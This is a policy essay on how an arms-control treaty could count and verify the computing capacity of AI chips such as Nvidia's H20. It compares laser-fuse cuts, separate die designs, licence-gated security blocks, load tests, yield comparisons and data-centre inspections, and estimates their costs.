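A treaty between states that make their own chips should start from built capacity. It would assign each die design a capacity, as START I assigned each missile type a number of warheads, and a maker could lower that figure only through changes that inspectors had confirmed. The case is clearest when silicon is absent, so the proposed B30A, for example, would count as one die without dispute.

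Rules could give a maker partial credit for restricting a chip. The H20, for example, has two separate restrictions, and its maker might be able to prove permanence for only one of them.

| What the maker proves is permanent | Count for 100,000 H20s, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 109,000 |
| The matrix slowdown only | 28,000 |
| The 66 disabled units only | 59,000 |
| Both | 15,000 |

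A maker that could prove only one of them should choose the slowdown, which is worth far more. The table also shows what is at stake if a proof is wrong. A treaty could limit the damage by capping the total credit, as START I did at 1,250 warheads. If each state could claim at most 20,000 H100-equivalents of credit for locked chips, a state whose locks all failed on the same day would gain at most 20,000 H100-equivalents that inspectors had not counted.

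## Which checks would catch a die that can be unlocked?

A cap on credit limits the damage when locks fail, but inspectors still have to decide which locks should get any credit. If a state set some chips faster than it declared, a speed test on one of those chips would reveal it. But a state might instead set every chip as declared and keep a way to speed them all up later. A speed test would then find nothing wrong, because the chips would still be running at their declared speeds.

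### Leaving the extra circuits out

The most reliable remedy is a separate die design for each declared class of chip. If a state declares a product with 78 compute units, the masks for that product print 78 units and a few spares, and an inspector counts them with an infrared camera. With six spares, the die would have 84 units, so switching them all on would add at most 8%.

The design also has to leave out most of the matrix circuits. A die with 78 units, each with the full matrix rate of an H100 unit, would have a TPP of about 9,350, almost four times the H20's. Inspectors would therefore need to count the units and examine the inside of one under an electron microscope.

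This measure exposes a fast die declared as a slow one. It doesn't catch chips from an undeclared production line, and it leaves some doubt about clock speed.

If the extra design cost $100 million, it would add $100 per chip on a run of a million and $1,000 on a run of 100,000. The maker would recover some of that because more of the smaller dies fit on each wafer. The delay may matter more. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, roughly estimate that adding security hardware to all the leading AI chip designs would take one to four years. Removing units might be quicker, but it would still take far longer than the few weeks Nvidia took to have H20 samples ready. The US would also have to fix its density formula, which currently penalises the smaller die.

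Checking the matrix circuits against the maker's design files reveals much more than counting units, which shows only the floor plan. A competitor could photograph that on any chip it bought.

### Cutting circuits while inspectors watch

A maker that wants to keep one design could permanently disable the extra circuits with inspectors present. Laser fuses suit this best because the cuts are visible under an ordinary microscope. After testing the wafer, the maker cuts the links for the extra circuits, and inspectors examine randomly chosen dies before any leave the site.

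An H20-like chip would need 66 links cut to disable units and another 78 cut to slow the matrix circuits in the units that stay on. With two links for each of its 144 units, the die would have 288 links. Even at 1,000 square micrometres each, they would take up less than 0.04% of the die, not counting the wiring.

Inspectors who watch the links being cut can catch a state that calls a limit permanent while keeping a way to lift it. This check is conclusive only if nothing else on the die can override the links, so inspectors also need the design of the wiring between each link and its unit, and a few stripped dies to confirm it. They also have to account for every die from the end of fabrication, because watching the cuts can't catch dies that never reach the cutting room.

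Nuclear inspectors have equipment for guarding stored items. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe a "laser curtain", which combines cameras with laser scanners to detect unauthorised movement around guarded items. They also recommend placing every camera within view of another. Their recommendations are for data centres, but a storeroom of uncut wafers is smaller and should be easier to watch.

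The main drawback for the maker is lost flexibility. It can't turn a cut die into a better product when demand shifts, and it has to choose each die's product before the tests that follow packaging. The cuts could also show inspectors who saw enough dies where the fab's faults tend to fall, because a sensible maker would cut faulty units first.

### Units that stay off without a licence

If a default-off design relies on fuses to enable its units, the maker has to show that nobody can program the remaining fuses. In a more ambitious version, someone other than the maker decides whether to enable the units.

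*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the die, each controlling a circuit that the chip needs. Each block's allowance is zero when the chip powers up. The block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to an outside authority. The authority signs a licence for that number, and the block checks the signature before raising its allowance. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and at zero the block stops the circuit it controls. Licences can't be reused because every request has a new random number.

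Petrie's design would stop the whole chip. A treaty could instead apply the idea only to the dormant units and the slowed matrix circuits. The chip would then run at its declared speed without a licence, and the state would need the treaty body's permission to run it faster. States might accept this more readily than a switch that turns off everything. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects many states to reject any system that lets one outside power disable their chips.

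The lock and the authority's public key, which Petrie wires permanently into the circuit, are both part of the printed layout. This helps an inspector at a fab, because a few stripped dies are good evidence about every chip made from the same masks. They never provide such evidence about a fuse setting or a firmware file. The maker doesn't hold the signing key, and Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use it.

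Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100-sized die. Ansari thinks that limit looks tight once designers add protection against physical attacks. No leading chip has such blocks, and they would not help with the millions of chips already sold. They would also require the most disclosure of the six measures, because inspectors would have to check nearly the whole layout to be sure the blocks control every route to the extra computing power.

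The commercial precedent is Intel On Demand. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) cites it as a working example of chip licensing but calls research on licensing for AI hardware "nascent".

### Testing finished chips

Load tests are already part of US export law, under the January 2026 rule on sales to China. The laboratory that tests the chips must confirm that their specifications are "at or below" the figures in the licence application. The laboratory may not have a financial interest in the sale beyond its fee, and the Bureau of Industry and Security can disqualify it at any time.

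A load test gives only a lower limit on a chip's speed, so it can't fully establish how fast the chip can run. The rule also doesn't cover later firmware changes. Load tests therefore expose chips that leave the factory with a faster setting than declared, but they miss a setting that the state changes later.

These tests place little burden on the maker, and inspectors learn little that a customer wouldn't. Gaining the other side's trust is harder. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, citing Reuters, describes officials in Beijing as deeply uneasy about possible tampering while the chips were in the United States. A treaty could reduce this worry by having chips tested in the country that made them, on the inspectors' computers and with the host watching.

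The American rule is too new to show how well such testing works. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China under it by late February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Verification may not have been the only reason for sending chips through American laboratories. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) links this route to the 25% tariff that the US government collects as the chips pass through the country.

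### Comparing the product mix with the yield

A fab that sells one die design as both a fast and a slow product will have some faulty dies that it can sell as the slow one. Inspectors can compare the number of slow chips the fab declares with the number that defects could explain.

Suppose a fab makes 10,000 wafers, or about 720,000 dies, and declares 360,000 of them slow chips with too many dead units for the flagship. Even at a high rate of 1 defect per square centimetre, at most about 20% of the dies, or 144,000, would have more than 12 defects. The other 216,000 slow chips need a different explanation.

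This comparison exposes working units declared dead. It does not help with a maker that openly disables good units, and it is weak for a product that is only a few per cent of output, since ordinary defects could account for that many disabled units.

The maker mainly has to keep good records and share its defect rate, which fabs usually treat as confidential. Inspectors shouldn't rely on the maker's figure anyway. They could power up a random sample of uncut dies and count the working units themselves, then report only whether the declared mix is plausible.

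### Going back to the data centre

Avellar and Grunewald's guide for US export enforcement covers checks the government could introduce within about a year. For an on-site inspection, the owner submits an inventory and a map of the racks. Inspectors then compare the serial numbers on a random sample of chips with the export records. Avellar and Grunewald rate these visits as highly effective but intrusive and costly.

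Checking the serial number on a label is only a first screen. Avellar and Grunewald point to the 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with Supermicro, who allegedly staged non-working replica servers for an inspection. They advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs, and they consider a cryptographic proof of identity from a powered-on chip stronger evidence than its label.

They also propose asking owners to return particular chips, chosen at random, within 24 to 48 hours. This would add little to normal maintenance. In one fleet of 1,056 Nvidia chips, staff already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. The returns are meant to show that the chips are still in the right country, but a treaty body could also test the speed of each chip it received.

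Adding speed tests is essential because current American efforts concentrate on where chips are, and an H20 running at an H100's speed would pass a location check if it was in its declared building. On 30 November, Nvidia began requiring newer cloud companies outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The proposed Chip Security Act, which Congress may add to its annual defence bill, would require some way of verifying the location of exported AI chips.

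The Act's backers and the chip industry disagree about whether tracking is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bills gained a supporter on 3 December, when the chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of stricter chip measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

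One of the Act's options is a "periodic" on-site audit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections have to come at random or at very short notice. Unpredictable timing matters even more for checking chips' speed than for checking their location. The 100,000 unlocked chips in the earlier example would need about a month to perform 10^26 operations, so an annual visit could easily miss the whole run. If unannounced visits average one a month and each is independent of the last, the chance that none falls within a given 30 days is 37% (e^−1). If they average one a week, the chance is about 1%.

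Power meters can monitor chips between inspectors' visits. Petrie and Aarne note that power readings are hard to falsify without physical changes. The US rule already requires exporters to state a chip's peak power at its highest TPP, so inspectors can compare the readings with that figure. But a chip can become much faster without exceeding the H20's declared 400 watts, so inspectors still need a speed test even when power use looks normal. Ansari adds that nobody has published the false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use alone.

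Data-centre checks can expose missing chips, substitutes and chips running too fast during the visit, but they miss changes between visits. A ten-minute test on 300 chips uses only 50 chip-hours, but removing even one chip can interrupt a training run that depends on thousands. The owner also has to reveal the site's size and layout, and should clear its own data from any server before inspectors use it.

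### Signed reports and the maker's firmware

Checking chips would be far more convenient if they could report their own identity and activity. Ansari sorts 20 hardware measures by readiness and finds that physical inspection and coarse power monitoring are usable now. A registry of chips needs engineering work but no new research. Proof of identity is about as close to ready if it builds on features in current chips. Making it strong enough for a treaty requires more research and development, as do on-chip meters and off-switches.

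In the signed reports that O'Gara and colleagues describe, each chip measures its own activity and signs the result with a key that never leaves the chip. An inspector can use the signature to confirm which chip sent the figure, but the figure is accurate only if the chip's circuits and firmware work as claimed. O'Gara and colleagues worry mainly about chip owners who tamper with the hardware, and they leave open whether existing protections for signed firmware are strong enough.

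Avellar and Grunewald make a similar assumption when they propose checking a chip's location by timing its replies to servers at known places. The chip's manufacturer would write the firmware, supply the secret keys and set up the servers. They estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is cheap for an American regulator that can punish Nvidia for cheating, but the check offers little protection when the manufacturer works for the state under inspection.

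Ansari recognises part of this problem. The H100 already has counters that count its operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and software reads them through firmware. Ansari therefore considers them the weakest form of metering against a determined adversary. Ansari also argues that a state's most serious option is to compromise a chip during design or manufacture, because attacking finished chips one by one doesn't scale. This is a good reason not to accept an H20-like chip's own report that it is an H20.

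The best way around the problem is Petrie and Aarne's proposal to add a small, separate processor with a published design, which auditors could compare with scans of randomly chosen chips. In their strictest version, everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through this processor, so its checks don't depend on the AI chip's firmware. It could count the work being done and detect an H20 performing like an H100. They hoped such processors would be in large-scale use by 2027, but Ansari still classes them as needing research and development.

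Ansari argues that treaty hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find later. A cut link or a broken seal can meet that standard, but a properly signed firmware update can't, because it requires no tampering.

| Measure | False declaration it exposes | What it misses | Main cost to the maker | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate die design | A fast die declared as slow | Undeclared production; clock speed | A second design and a delay, possibly of years | Floor plan and matrix circuits |
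| Observed cuts | A reversible limit declared as permanent | Dies that never reach the cutting room | No later upgrades | Where faults occur |
| Units off without a licence | A limit that the maker could lift alone | Existing chips; circuits that no block controls | A new design and at least 0.5% of the die | Most of the layout |
| Load tests | Chips already set too fast | Later changes | A short delay | Very few |
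| Yield comparison | Working units declared as dead | Good units disabled openly; small product lines | Record-keeping | Defect rate |
| Data-centre checks | Missing, substituted or speeded-up chips | Changes between visits | Interrupted work | Size and layout of the site |

### One product from wafer to data centre

Suppose a state declares 100,000 H20-like chips and wants the treaty body to count them as 15,000 H100-equivalents instead of 109,000. Its chip design includes added laser links that can disable whole units and slow the matrix circuits. The state makes 1,400 wafers with 72 dies each, for a total of 100,800 dies.

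The state hands over the layout before production starts. Inspectors strip a few dies from the first wafers, confirm that the die has 144 units, and trace the wiring from the links. They then know the most that any of these dies could do at the declared clock speed, and have some assurance that no other circuit can override a cut link.

Next, inspectors count the wafers leaving the fab and the dies entering the cutting room, to make sure no uncut dies have gone elsewhere. The state should have 100,000 good dies and 800 rejects, and inspectors watch it destroy the rejects. If those 800 dies went missing and all of them worked, they would provide the computing power of about 870 H100s.

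The maker cuts each die 144 times in the cutting room, and inspectors examine a random sample under a microscope. This addresses the largest doubt, whether the state can restore the missing speed later. The yield comparison isn't needed because the state admits it is disabling good units. It would be needed if the state claimed the units were already dead and asked to skip the cutting.

After packaging, inspectors choose 300 finished chips and run them under load. If 1% of the 100,000 chips were set to run like H100s, this sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99^300). That 1% would hide about 850 H100-equivalents, and inspectors would be even more likely to detect a larger deception. The test also checks the inspectors' understanding of the design, because a chip that exceeded its declared speed after all 144 cuts would prove that they had misunderstood the links.

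Inspectors record each chip's identity and then look for the same chips in the data centre. Their visits mainly confirm that the state hasn't swapped in uncut chips. New firmware might still raise the clock speed, but the H20's units already do ordinary arithmetic at least as fast as the H100's, so the gain would probably be small.

Suppose the state skips the cuts and relies on signed firmware. The layout would match, every die would be accounted for, and all 300 chips would pass their test, yet the state could unlock about 85,000 H100-equivalents between two visits. Load tests and data-centre visits are useful, but a maker shouldn't get credit for them without a cut, a missing circuit or a lock whose key the maker doesn't hold.

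### Why not count every die at full speed?

Most of these steps would be unnecessary if the treaty counted every die at its full capacity. Inspectors would still need to check the layout, agree on a maximum clock speed and keep track of the dies, but they could drop the observed cuts, the licences, the yield comparison and the speed tests. This objection is correct for a state that makes its own chips and can accept the higher count.

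The argument for counting chips at full capacity is much less convincing for a state that bought its chips from someone else. A full-capacity rule would count China's H20s as about 1.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 220,000. China doesn't hold Nvidia's signing key and may have no practical way to use the extra capacity. It would have little reason to sign a treaty that counted it as having seven times the computing power it had.

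The checks can also be optional for new chips, so that a maker could either accept the full count or pay for a check that lowers it. In the example, proving both restrictions would free about 94,000 H100-equivalents of the state's allowance. At $100 million, a separate die design would cost about $1,100 per H100-equivalent freed, and observed cuts would probably cost less. For a run of 5,000 chips, the same design would cost about $21,000 per H100-equivalent, and the maker might reasonably prefer the full count.

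H20s already in use are harder to deal with because inspectors can't watch links being cut on a die that is sealed in its package. Negotiators would have to agree on how much computing capacity to count for each one. They would have reason to set that figure well below full capacity, because a foreign company holds the key, but still above the H20's declared speed, because hobbyists unlocked Nvidia's mining card without a key.
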